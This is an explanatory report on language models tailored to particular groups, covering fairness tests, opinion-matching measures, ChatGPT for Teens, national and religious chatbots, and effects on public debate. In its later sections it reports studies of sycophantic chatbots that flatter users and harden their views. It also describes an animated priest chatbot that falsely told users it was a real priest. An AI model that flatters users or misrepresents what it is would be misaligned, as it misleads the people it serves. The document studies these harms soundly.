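| Pooled, ignoring who is asking | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| Personalised, without distillation | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.67 | 74.47 | 82.73 | 49.41 |
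| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

Minority accuracy rose by 18 points on one dataset and 43 on the other, with almost no loss of accuracy for the majority. Most of that gain came from telling the model who was asking, which the method in the second row already does. Distillation added about five points for the minority on each dataset. The specialist models were still 8 to 12 points more accurate for their own groups, so a minority that can reliably reach its own model still has a reason to want one.

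PAFO needs no group label after training, but it needs a user ID and some of the user's past choices, so it can't do the same for a first-time visitor. Its groups also consist of people who share preferences, not demographic traits. On PersonalLLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support among other users. On DSP, it is three preference types, each held by 5% of users. Demographic groups overlap far more in what they want, so distilling specialist models for them would probably help less.

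### Combining the groups' answers

A city may want to know what its residents think as a whole. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 method, uses models fine-tuned on texts from different communities. For survey questions, it averages the models' answer distributions with equal weight. A developer can add a community by training one more model, but each model gives only one distribution for its whole community and does not separate the views within it.

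*Demographic Pluralism* replaces the trained modules with prompts. For each question, the method chooses the relevant attributes, lists their combinations, and uses a language model to discard implausible ones. It then writes several perspectives for each remaining group, gets a spread of answers from each perspective, and averages them. Its error was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than Modular Pluralism's, depending on the model and the test.

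The method estimates a group's size by multiplying the shares of its attributes, as if age, religion and education were unrelated. Weighting the groups by these sizes worked slightly worse than treating them all equally. The estimated opinions of larger groups had larger errors, which may explain this result. The method is useful for a rough first estimate where no survey exists, but it should not be used to decide how to answer a particular resident.

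### Updating and safety-testing

An adapter is trained to correct one particular set of weights, so when the developer moves to a newer base model, every group needs a new adapter. The developer can reuse the preference data, so updating the adapters mainly takes computing time and another round of tests.

Adapters for different groups can share storage more easily than they can share test results. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests even when the training data are harmless, and the group adapters described earlier differed in how readily they abandoned correct answers. If one adapter passes a test, that is therefore weak evidence that another will. Running about 2,200 test prompts on each of 108 models produces nearly 240,000 replies. Another AI model can grade those cheaply, but a panel of each group's members can't review that many.

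If a full set of tests costs the same for every model, testing costs 100 times as much per user for a group of 1,000 as for a group of 100,000. A city under pressure to save money will be tempted to test the small groups' models less, although those models have the least training data and are the most likely to fail.

Testing CuMA's eight adapters one at a time isn't enough, because the router can select any of 28 pairs at each layer and changes its selection as the text goes on. The tests have to cover many profiles as well as many prompts. With one fixed adapter per group, a developer can at least withdraw a faulty adapter and return its users to the base model without changing anyone else's answers.

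## Testing whether a group is better off with its own model

A separate model helps a group only if its members do better with it than with the general model or any other group's model. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, turned this idea into a test for models that make medical predictions. They found that using patients' group membership often improved predictions on average but made them worse for some groups. Developers can run the same test on language models, but satisfaction is harder to measure than prediction error, and most studies of group alignment have instead measured how well a model's answers match the group's opinions.

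### Two conditions

Let R_g(h) be the share of people in group g for whom model h makes a wrong prediction. Write h₀ for a general model that ignores group membership, and h_g for the predictions meant for group g. Suriyakumar and colleagues require that

R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) for every group g

R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′) for every group g and every other group g′

The first condition, called rationality, is that no group would get better predictions from the general model. The second, called envy-freeness, is that no group would get better predictions from another group's model.

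If rationality fails for a group, its members do better by leaving the question about their group blank, and if envy-freeness fails, they do better by giving a false answer. One model in the study predicted which patients with acute kidney injury would die in intensive care. For men whose race was recorded as "other", the error rate would have been 5.6 percentage points lower if they had reported any other race. Residents who choose their group in a city's settings menu would have the same reason to answer falsely if their own group's model served them badly.

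Both conditions concern a group's average, so a model can meet them and still be worse for some members. Suriyakumar and colleagues treat them as minimum requirements. A patient might reasonably decide that a slightly better prediction isn't worth revealing their HIV status.

### How a better average can hide a loss

Suriyakumar and colleagues trained two models to screen 1,152 patients for sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing during sleep. Both were logistic regressions, which estimate risk from a weighted sum of facts about the patient. Only one included the patient's sex and age group. The table gives their error rates on the patients used for training.

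| Group | Patients | General model | With sex and age | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | −11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | +2.8 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | −1.2 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | −0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | +2.6 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | −2.8 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | −1.0 |

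Overall error fell by one percentage point, but it rose for men under 30 and women over 60. These increases were small, amounting to about one more error among the men and three among the women. On new patients, the model that used sex and age did worse by 1.0 point on average and by 9.6 points for the worst-off group. The 9.6-point figure is unreliable because the youngest groups had only about ten people each in the test data, so one patient could change a group's error rate by ten points.

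Such losses can occur when a model is misspecified, meaning its form can't represent how the outcome depends on group membership. The sleep apnoea model had one adjustment for sex and one for age. If women and young people both tend to have a higher risk, the model adds both adjustments for young women, even if their actual risk is low.

Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate this with 101 invented patients. All 25 young men and all 25 older women have a disease, while none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. A general model predicts that nobody has it and makes 50 errors. The best model with separate adjustments for sex and age predicts the disease for everyone except older men. It makes 24 errors, but all of them are for young women, for whom the general model was always right. Systems that add an adapter for age to one for sex, such as PARADE, run the same risk.

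Training a separate model for each group avoids this problem, but each model has less data to learn from. In the sleep apnoea test, separate models lowered error on new patients by 7.0 points overall and by 21.7 points for the group that gained most. The worst-off group's error still rose by 7.8 points. On another dataset of 7,797 patients, grouped by HIV status and age, separate models lowered overall error by 0.4 points but raised the worst-off group's error by 23.3 points.

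No single technique avoided these losses on all six medical datasets, so Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend checking every model and giving each group the one that works best for it. In the kidney example, using race had raised the error rate for Black men and for men listed as "other", and returning both groups to the general model removed the harm. A developer who picks models this way should confirm the choice on data from new people, because the best result among several is partly due to luck.

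### A table of groups and models

For a language model, satisfaction can take the place of error. Let S(g, π) be the share of group g's members who are satisfied with the replies of model π. With π₀ for the general model, the conditions become

S(g, π_g) ≥ S(g, π₀) and S(g, π_g) ≥ S(g, π_g′)

To check them, a city needs every group's satisfaction with every group's model. The figures in this example are invented.

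| Members asked | General model | Limited-mobility model | Young adults' model | Older residents' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with limited mobility | 61% | 74% | 48% | 66% |
| Young adults without cars | 70% | 52% | 78% | 55% |
| Older residents | 68% | 71% | 50% | 63% |

The first two groups are happiest with their own models. Older residents would be better off with the general model than with their own, and better still with the model for people with limited mobility. The city could give them that model and stop paying to maintain a separate one for older residents.

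With m groups, the city compares each group's own model with the general model and with the other m − 1 groups' models, which makes m² comparisons. Three groups need 9, the 13 groups in Zhao and colleagues' study would need 169, and 108 combinations of attributes would need 11,664. Comparing the 13 groups only within each attribute, such as men with women, would reduce the 169 comparisons to 35.

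If none of the models really differed, about eight of the 169 tests would still show a difference by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A stricter threshold reduces these false alarms but makes real harm harder to detect.

Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, worked out how far any such test can be trusted. A test can declare that every group gains when one of them loses, or it can miss a real gain. For d groups of n people each and a gain of at least ε for every group, the rates of these two errors in the worst case add up to at least

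1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(n/2) / √d

(The paper states this for the average of the two rates. But a test that always gives the same answer has an average of 50%, and the bound can exceed that, so it can only hold for the sum.)

Suppose the city asks 385 people in each of 13 groups. For a gain of one percentage point, the lower bound on a test's error is 70%, compared with 100% for guessing. For a gain of five points, the formula gives a number below zero, so it no longer rules out a reliable test. Real data may be easier than the worst case, but the city shouldn't promise every group a one-point improvement on this much evidence.

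The formula covers outcomes that are either right or wrong. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to continuous scores, which would include satisfaction ratings. They found that in some real datasets, no test could reliably establish whether each group gained. They also proved that using group membership can leave a model's accuracy unchanged while making its predictions harder to explain for some groups.

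### Why satisfaction is harder to measure

Members have to judge each new model's replies about car-free streets, because there is no correct answer to check them against. A patient either has sleep apnoea or doesn't, so one diagnosis can be used to test any number of models. If 385 members made each of the 169 comparisons, the city would need 65,065 judgements. Members also shouldn't know which model wrote which reply, because they may favour the one labelled as their group's.

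People can be satisfied with a reply that is wrong. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked the facts in 50 conversations from PRISM, the dataset of conversations and ratings described earlier. Of the twelve responses that made factual claims, nine contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most errors. Another user dismissed correct replies about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. The sample is tiny, but these results are reason enough to have someone check the facts separately from user satisfaction.

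Flattery and agreement can also raise ratings. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) offers a useful design for measuring demand. Participants made decisions after talking to either a standard chatbot or a more sycophantic one, without knowing which they had. They rated how useful and enjoyable the conversation was, then chose whether a future conversation should use the same chatbot. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices could determine which chatbot they got. A city could offer members a similar choice between their group's model and the general one, since a choice with consequences is better evidence than a rating. The city should also check how good the members' decisions were.

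### What opinion match leaves out

Opinion match is easier to measure because the members have already answered the survey. By this measure, Zhao and colleagues' DPO models met the second condition on average, matching their own group on 40.6% of disputed questions and other groups on 28.0%. But Zhao and colleagues caution that a good match doesn't show that the alignment procedure served the group well.

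The score also depends on what counts as a match. Suppose a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four answers. A model that always gives the most common answer gets a perfect score on Zhao and colleagues' measure. Another common measure is total variation, which takes the difference between the model's share and the group's share for each answer, adds up the sizes of these differences and halves the total, so 0 is a perfect match. The same model scores 0.6 on this measure, while a model that picks among the four answers at random scores 0.2.

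Even with one measure, the way researchers collect a model's answers can change the result. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) used total variation to measure how far the answers of GPT-4, now long outdated, were from groups' real answers. The distance was 0.229 when GPT-4 wrote out percentages, 0.278 when it wrote a sequence of 30 sample answers, and 0.550 when the researchers read off the probabilities it gave to each option. Giving every option the same probability scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did better than that with the first two methods and worse with the third. A developer should therefore measure opinion match in the form in which people will use the model, which for a chat assistant is its written replies.

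A model can also match a group's answers to each question separately and still get wrong which answers go together. Suppose half of a group supports each of two policies, and nobody supports both or opposes both. A model that answers each question independently gets the average right for both, but half of its simulated members support both policies or oppose both, which no real member does.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, whose adapters were trained on Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman, where members of one group answer questions. The adapters matched most groups' answers better than the prompts did, but were worse at reproducing which answers rise and fall together from group to group. This difference was larger when the researchers combined the questions into 12 themes, such as ethical values. The correlation between the real and simulated patterns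 was then 0.240 for the prompts and −0.018 for the adapters, so the adapters did not reproduce how the themes relate. The adapters did come slightly closer than the prompts to the actual strength of the links between single questions.

Each link rests on the average answers of only ten groups, so the test doesn't show whether one simulated person's answers are consistent with each other. To test that, the researchers suggest having a model complete a whole survey, with each answer depending on the ones before. Some of the groups are also oddly defined. "Old people", for example, meant anyone born in or before 1980, because the forum defined it that way.

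### Members want more than agreement

A model that perfectly reproduced a group's opinions might still not be the assistant its members want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read 1,500 PRISM participants' descriptions of how an AI model should behave.

| What participants wrote | Share |
|---|---|
| Asked for truthfulness | 49% |
| Asked for a helpful, friendly or caring manner | 23% |
| Objected to AI that is biased or tries to influence users | 18% |
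| Asked for some kind of customisation | 12% |
| Asked for no personalisation | 1% |

Few people asked for anything like a group-aligned model. The 12% includes those who only wanted a different tone for work and for storytelling, a distinction suggested by the question. One participant asked for responses that "align with my religious viewpoints". Participants wrote only a few sentences about whatever came to mind, so those who didn't ask for such a model wouldn't necessarily reject one. Two people coding the same statements also agreed only moderately on which values were present.

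Some people who asked for truthfulness meant that they wanted expert consensus, others wanted every side of a question, and a few wanted claims that others might find offensive. In an exploratory analysis, people with graduate or professional degrees were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and men were about 12 points less likely to ask for a friendly manner. A model trained only on a group's survey opinions wouldn't learn these preferences, even though they affect its conversations.

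A member may also want help that conflicts with the group's opinion. Someone with limited mobility who asks how often the streets close needs an accurate answer, even if most of the group believes they close more often. If satisfaction is the only measure, a model might score lower for correcting that belief.

### Choosing an assistant that shares one's politics

When people have to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning assistant, most choose the one closer to their own politics. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and wrote from a left-leaning perspective, and the other searched right-leaning outlets and wrote from a right-leaning perspective. In one experiment, 293 Americans chose between them after seeing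 examples of the outlets each used. The left-leaning chatbot was chosen by 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

The experiment offered no neutral chatbot, so it can't show how many participants would have preferred one. Participants may also have chosen based on which news outlets were familiar rather than which chatbot shared their views. Even so, more than a third of conservatives chose the other side's chatbot, so a city that assigned models by party would often give people a model they wouldn't have chosen.

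The right-leaning chatbot, which conservatives chose more often, was also somewhat less accurate. Across two experiments, it correctly identified 80% to 86% of true headlines, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning one. Users couldn't easily detect the errors. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, users' trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale.

In the other experiment, 412 people used both chatbots. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, mostly whether or not the chatbot shared the user's politics. The main exception was true headlines that favoured the other side, which gained less trust when the user saw the chatbot as politically distant. On this evidence, matching a chatbot's politics to the user's affects which chatbot people choose far more than whether they accept its corrections.

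Neutrality also appeals to many people. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a study in which 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, and raised reported satisfaction. This study compared neutral answers with the models' usual ones, whereas He and colleagues compared two partisan chatbots. Neither study tested a neutral assistant against one that shares the user's politics, a comparison a city would need before paying for separate models.

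An assistant that disagrees can be useful too. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) assigned Democrats and Republicans to talk with a GPT-4.1 chatbot, varying whether its party identity and its position on an issue each matched the participant's own. As the title states, challenging people's partisan expectations reduced polarisation. On a more practical level, a member of the disability organisation preparing to speak against street closures at a council meeting could learn more from a model that argues for the closures.

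## Systems already built for one group

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, is probably the most widely used assistant that behaves differently for one demographic group. It follows rules that adults wrote for teenagers. For most assistants built for one country or religion, a government, company or church similarly sets the standard. Nearly all models that learn from group members' own judgements are research models.

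### Minors

OpenAI chose teenagers under 18 as a group. In December 2025 it added principles for them to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety before other goals, to encourage support from people offline, to "treat teens like teens", and to set clear expectations.

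According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company tightened the principles when it launched the teen version. The earlier safeguards covered romantic and sexual roleplay. The revised rules also prohibit the model from using any romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence, or implying that it has feelings or consciousness.

Some of the changes are meant to withhold what a teenager asks for. When a user seems to be taking a shortcut on homework, a reminder suggests Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of giving the solution. Parents can set hours when Study Mode is on by default. A model trained on teenagers' choices between replies might well learn to give the solution, since a pupil with homework due tomorrow may prefer that reply.

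The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute at the American non-profit Common Sense Media, describes the product as "not a separate app or model" but a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also added new under-18 protections in post-training, so that the model applies stricter limits when a user is known or predicted to be a minor. The same weights therefore serve adults and teenagers, much like the single model with a group label described earlier.

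Adults made the judgements behind the rules. OpenAI showed a draft to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association, and cites developmental science and its own networks of physicians and well-being specialists. It does not mention teenage labellers in its announcements. OpenAI has also released teen safety policies for other developers, so its view of what teenagers need may spread well beyond ChatGPT.

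Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, took a blunter approach in November 2025 and closed open-ended chat to under-18s altogether.

### Estimating a user's age

ChatGPT has an adult version and a teen version, and users can't choose between them. An account gets the teen version if its owner gives an age from 13 to 17, or if OpenAI's software predicts that the owner is under 18. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page from late 2026, lists some of the signals the software uses: the general topics of conversation, the times of day when the person uses ChatGPT, and how long the account has existed. A prediction can override the date of birth given at sign-up.

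An adult who is placed in the teen version can send a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, a verification company, which deletes it within seven days. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. When the rollout began in January 2026, OpenAI promised that users wrongly placed in the teen version would always have a fast way to confirm their age. By late 2026 only some accounts had this option, although adults could still use it at any time if an updated prediction had moved them out of the adult version.

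The two possible errors do different amounts of harm. Suppose that leaving a minor in the adult version is k times as bad as putting an adult in the teen version, and that the software gives a probability p that the user is a minor. Moving the account does less expected harm when

p × k > 1 − p, which means p > 1 / (1 + k)

If treating a minor as an adult is nine times as bad as treating an adult as a minor, the system should move anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a minor to the teen version. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would default to the teen version when it was not confident of someone's age, which implies a low threshold.

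A low threshold for classing users as minors catches many adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026, said that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week and that the age-detection software had at times classed roughly 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, 12 million minors would be in the wrong version. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so roughly 900 million are adults. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of them (an invented figure), the teen version would have 45 million adults and 88 million minors, so about a third of its users would be adults. Some adults have objected to giving more personal details to correct the mistake, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

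An outside test by the Youth AI Safety Institute found the opposite problem. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework from accounts registered to adults, and none of the accounts moved to the teen version (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). A week is a short time for software that looks at patterns of use, but the testers also wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, yet the age-prediction system left the accounts in the adult version.

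### Whether the teen version protects teenagers

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult conversations in six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. With the under-18 protections on, the model followed the company's teen standards better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. The test compares two models under the same rules, so it doesn't show how much the rules help.

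The Youth AI Safety Institute came closer to measuring that. It tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026 and reran the same prompts after the launch, with more than 4,000 prompts in all. Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, and it encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before. But for prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Fowler also reports that the share of replies directing the teenager to a particular kind of health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

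The fall may have come from a change of model between the two rounds rather than from the teen version, since OpenAI released new models in September. Running the prompts on adult and teen accounts on the same day would distinguish between the two explanations.

Other failures don't depend on the comparison. During Study Hours set by a parent, Study Mode offered a "Show me the answer" button 43% of the time, and a pupil could leave the mode by deleting a prefix from the message. When testers discussed suicide or self-harm on new accounts linked to a parent, the parent got no alert, even after an hour. The testers received four alerts, all from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but Fowler says some failures came well after that period.

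The Institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep them off it until the protections work. The Institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it reviews, though it says they do not influence its findings. In *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Axios expected the launch to revive the argument over whether teenagers should use chatbots at all. The test results considerably strengthen the case that they should not.

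These results are relevant to the first condition from the medical study described earlier, that no group should do worse with its own model than with the general one. Satisfaction would be the wrong measure for teenagers, because a pupil may prefer the adult version for doing their homework. OpenAI and the Institute both scored replies against standards set by adults, which suits a product meant to protect its users, including from some things they want.

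### Countries

A country's government can ask for its own version of a model, and many have. In May 2025 OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, with a first goal of ten projects. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) described how far the company would customise ChatGPT for these countries as one of the big questions.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) allows localisation to change ChatGPT's language or tone, but not the substance of the facts or the balance between them. If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It must disclose anything added in the same way. Users would then at least know that the answer had changed, unlike the users in the earlier test whose personas led Qwen3-Max to frame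 border security differently.

These promises cover products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. Separate limits, on matters such as mass surveillance, apply to every use of its models. A ministry that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's technology would have to respect those limits, but the promise about balance may not apply to it.

The first pilot OpenAI described is for students in Estonia, who get it through ChatGPT Edu, the company's edition for education. The pilot incorporates the local curriculum and teaching approaches, so the people who wrote those supplied the standard. OpenAI has not said whether it changed the prompt, the reference material or the weights, and its February announcement includes no test results.

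An Estonian version under these rules would still not be group-aligned in the sense used so far. If a user asked whether a city should close more streets to cars, the model could answer in Estonian and use Tallinn as its example, but the rules would not let it slant the evidence towards what most Estonians want.

The rules don't necessarily describe what ChatGPT does, since OpenAI calls the Model Spec partly a target for its models' behaviour. A fair test would ask the localised and ordinary versions the same factual questions, in the same language, several times each.

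Some countries build their own models. Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025, with openly published weights and training methods. For contested subjects, its developers wrote a charter based on Swiss civic principles such as neutrality and consensus, and used another language model to score replies against it. China has legally required chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023.

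All these systems are national, but their standards come from different sources: an American company, a group of researchers and a state. None of them was trained by asking a sample of citizens which replies they prefer. Yao and colleagues trained models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa on survey answers from people in each country, but these were small research models and were not offered to the public.

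### Religious and political chatbots

Believers seek out religious chatbots, so developers don't have to infer a user's faith. Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers questions about Catholicism by finding and citing relevant passages in Church documents that record the judgements of popes, councils and theologians.

Catholics often disagree with Church teaching. In a 2024 Pew survey, about six in ten American Catholics said abortion should be legal in all or most cases, a position the Church firmly rejects. A chatbot that follows Church teaching and a model trained on Catholics' most common answer would therefore give opposite answers on whether abortion should be legal. Either could be called a Catholic chatbot, but the second would poorly serve a user who wants to know what the Church teaches.

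Another Catholic project showed that it helps to have someone to complain to. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends the faith, launched an animated priest called Father Justin. The character told users he was a real priest. Catholics complained, and within days the organisation removed his title and collar.

The clearest political examples are deliberate experiments. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado fine-tuned one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models to give right-wing answers and called it RightWingGPT. The computing cost less than $300. For a later version, he used articles from conservative magazines such as *National Review* and excerpts from writers such as Thomas Sowell. He built a left-wing counterpart from *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker* and similar sources. Both models showed the intended political leaning in standard political quizzes.

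Those quiz results confirm that a developer can cheaply shift a model's politics. They can't show whether conservatives would recognise their own views in the model, because a handful of professional writers argue more consistently than most voters. Many Republican voters hold some positions that *National Review* would oppose.

The two partisan fact-checkers from He and colleagues, described in the previous section, needed no training. They differed only in their instructions and their news outlets, and the outlets again supplied the content. Zhao and colleagues' models for Democrats and Republicans are the exception, because their training data favoured the answers that each party's supporters had most often given in Pew surveys.

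### Representing a group or making rules for it

The table sorts these systems by where their standards come from.

| System | Source of its standards | Members' own judgements? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Teens | OpenAI's principles, with expert advice | No |
| ChatGPT for Estonian students | OpenAI's rules and the Estonian curriculum | No |
| Apertus | A charter written by its developers | No |
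| Magisterium AI | Church documents | No, apart from Church authorities |
| RightWingGPT | Conservative magazines and books | Only those of prominent writers |
| Yao and colleagues' country models | Survey answers | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues' party models | Survey answers | Yes, but only the most common ones |

Being in the "No" rows is not a fault in itself. In a 1967 book on representation, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of the word. A representative can resemble a group, as a jury is meant to resemble a town. A representative can also act in the group's interests without resembling it, as a guardian does for a child. Authority is a separate question of whether the group chose the representative and can remove them.

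ChatGPT for Teens is an attempt at guardianship. Its defenders can argue that a 14-year-old in a crisis should get a referral to a doctor even if they don't want one. That is a good argument for the rules, and it doesn't depend on the claim that the model represents teenagers. Evidence about harm would support the argument, so the hotline figures matter far more than how closely the model's opinions match those of teenagers.

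The party models, by contrast, somewhat resemble their groups, but no Democrat or Republican authorised them or can dismiss them. Survey respondents who told Pew about working hours did not agree to have a chatbot represent their party.

An advantage of written rules over training on judgements is that people can read them. A parent or teenager can find the sentence about emotional dependence in the under-18 principles and argue that it is too strict, which they couldn't do with an adapter's weights. If a group's labellers had taught a model to be evasive about eating disorders, the group's members might not find out until someone tested for it.

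But how well rules work depends on how well the people writing them know the group. "Treat teens like teens" is meant to prevent talking down to teenagers, and adults are poor judges of when they are doing that. OpenAI could ask teenagers which replies are less condescending and train on their choices, while leaving the rules on self-harm to clinicians.

The disability organisation is in a stronger position than any builder in the table because it can have its members vote on written rules, use their judgements to train the model, and replace the people in charge if the model turns out badly. A city that wrote careful rules for disabled residents could say that it had tried to serve them, but not that the model was theirs.

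## Effects on people outside the group, and on society

A model that suits its own group perfectly can still harm other people, who are affected by what members do on its advice. Critics of group models argue that they could harm outsiders, public debate, members who disagree with their own group, and the targets of a group's prejudice. The experimental evidence is mainly about public debate, while the arguments about the other three are largely about principle.

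### Decisions about other people

Zhao and colleagues' models for Democrats and Republicans gave opposite judgments about the man who left work to visit his grandmother in hospital. If his manager asked one of these models to draft a decision on whether to give him a written warning, the decision might depend on which party's model the manager used.

The employee bears that result, though he supplied none of the judgements used to train the model, can't make his manager use a different one, and may never learn which model wrote the warning. If people are owed some say in decisions about them, or at least some protection, the preferences of the manager's group can't be the only standard for the draft. This is a concrete example of how a group's model may affect the wider society, as the InstructGPT team warned.

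An assistant that agrees with managers can make them more confident in their opinions of their staff. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with such a model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. In one of these experiments, described in the 2025 preprint, people discussed a real dispute from their own past with a model for eight rounds. None of these models was group-aligned, but group training can also change how readily a model affirms its user.

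Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that many preferences concern how other people should behave, and that a system that counts these preferences automatically can restrict those people's freedom. For example, a group's view of when employees may leave work affects the employees, while its wish for short, plain answers affects only its own members.

A defender of group models can reply that a pooled model also affects people whose views it overrides, and the arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose 70% of one group and 20% of another think the hospital visit deserves a warning. If the employee's more lenient group supplies 90% of the judgements, 25% of the pooled judgements favour a warning, and the model's answer favours the employee. If his group supplies only 10%, the figure rises to 65% and the answer goes against him. Pooling therefore protects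 outsiders mainly when they are numerous.

This reply does not answer the employee's complaint, which is about power rather than averages. When a member of the disability organisation uses its model to write to the council about car-free streets, young adults without cars are also affected, but they can write their own letters, and the council decides. The employee has no comparable way to challenge his manager. For decisions like the manager's, a developer should switch off the group's adapter, as for hiring and credit, and have the model apply the employment contract and the law, which bind both sides.

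### Whether separate models divide the public

The worry about public debate has four steps:

1. People will use models that share their outlook.
2. Those models will give different groups different answers.
3. Talking to a model that agrees will make people's views more extreme, or narrow what they learn.
4. People who no longer share basic facts will find it harder to settle common questions, such as which streets to close.

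There is good evidence that politics influences which assistant people choose. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among four AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok and less likely to pick Claude. The gap between the parties was about 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 in a later one that paid for accurate answers.

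Feedback from politically divided audiences can make models give different answers. Törnberg and colleagues used DPO to train two copies of a model on simulated feedback, 90% from Democrats for one copy and 90% from Republicans for the other. They asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The two copies of a small Qwen model disagreed on 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. Some of this disagreement may be random variation between training runs, but the differences leaned in the expected partisan direction in all five runs for every model.

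In a simulation with 5,000 users and four models, these two processes reinforced each other. Slightly different models attracted different users, learned from them and became more different. This happened only when users cared enough about political fit and models responded strongly enough to feedback, so Törnberg and colleagues do not predict that it will happen in real markets. If a city trained one model per party, its models would differ from the start, even without this feedback loop.

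A single assistant can also divide people by adapting to each of them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared six systems using scripted users who were identical except for a stated political identity. Systems that were restrained on contentious subjects still adjusted their answers to the user's stated identity on harmless ones, such as pineapple on pizza. Grok also adjusted its answers on subjects like gun control, even though the user had revealed no opinion on them.

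### What agreement does to people's views

The evidence that agreement changes people is more mixed. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had about 220 Americans research a contested policy, such as universal health care, with a GPT-4-based search assistant that favoured their view, opposed it or stayed balanced.

| Assistant | Queries seeking support for the user's own view | Average shift towards the user's own side |
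|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 43% | 0.27 |
| Balanced | 16% | 0.00 |
| Disagreed with the user | 12% | 0.08 |

The difference in queries between the agreeing and the balanced assistant is large and statistically significant, but the difference in opinions, on a six-point scale, is just short of significance. Participants did not rate the agreeing assistant as significantly more biased than the balanced one, so they had little reason to correct for its slant.

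*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a larger study, found clearer effects on opinion in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with chatbots that agreed with them made people's views more extreme and more certain, and conversations with chatbots that disagreed did the reverse. People preferred the chatbots that agreed and saw them as unbiased. The one-sided choice of facts changed people's opinions, while feeling validated made the conversations enjoyable. This finding strengthens the case for giving every group the same facts.

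A study by other researchers, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, found no such hardening. A model tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's stated views on issues including housing and immigration. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that any conversation raised it. The two studies may conflict partly because trying to strengthen a view is not quite the same as readily agreeing with it.

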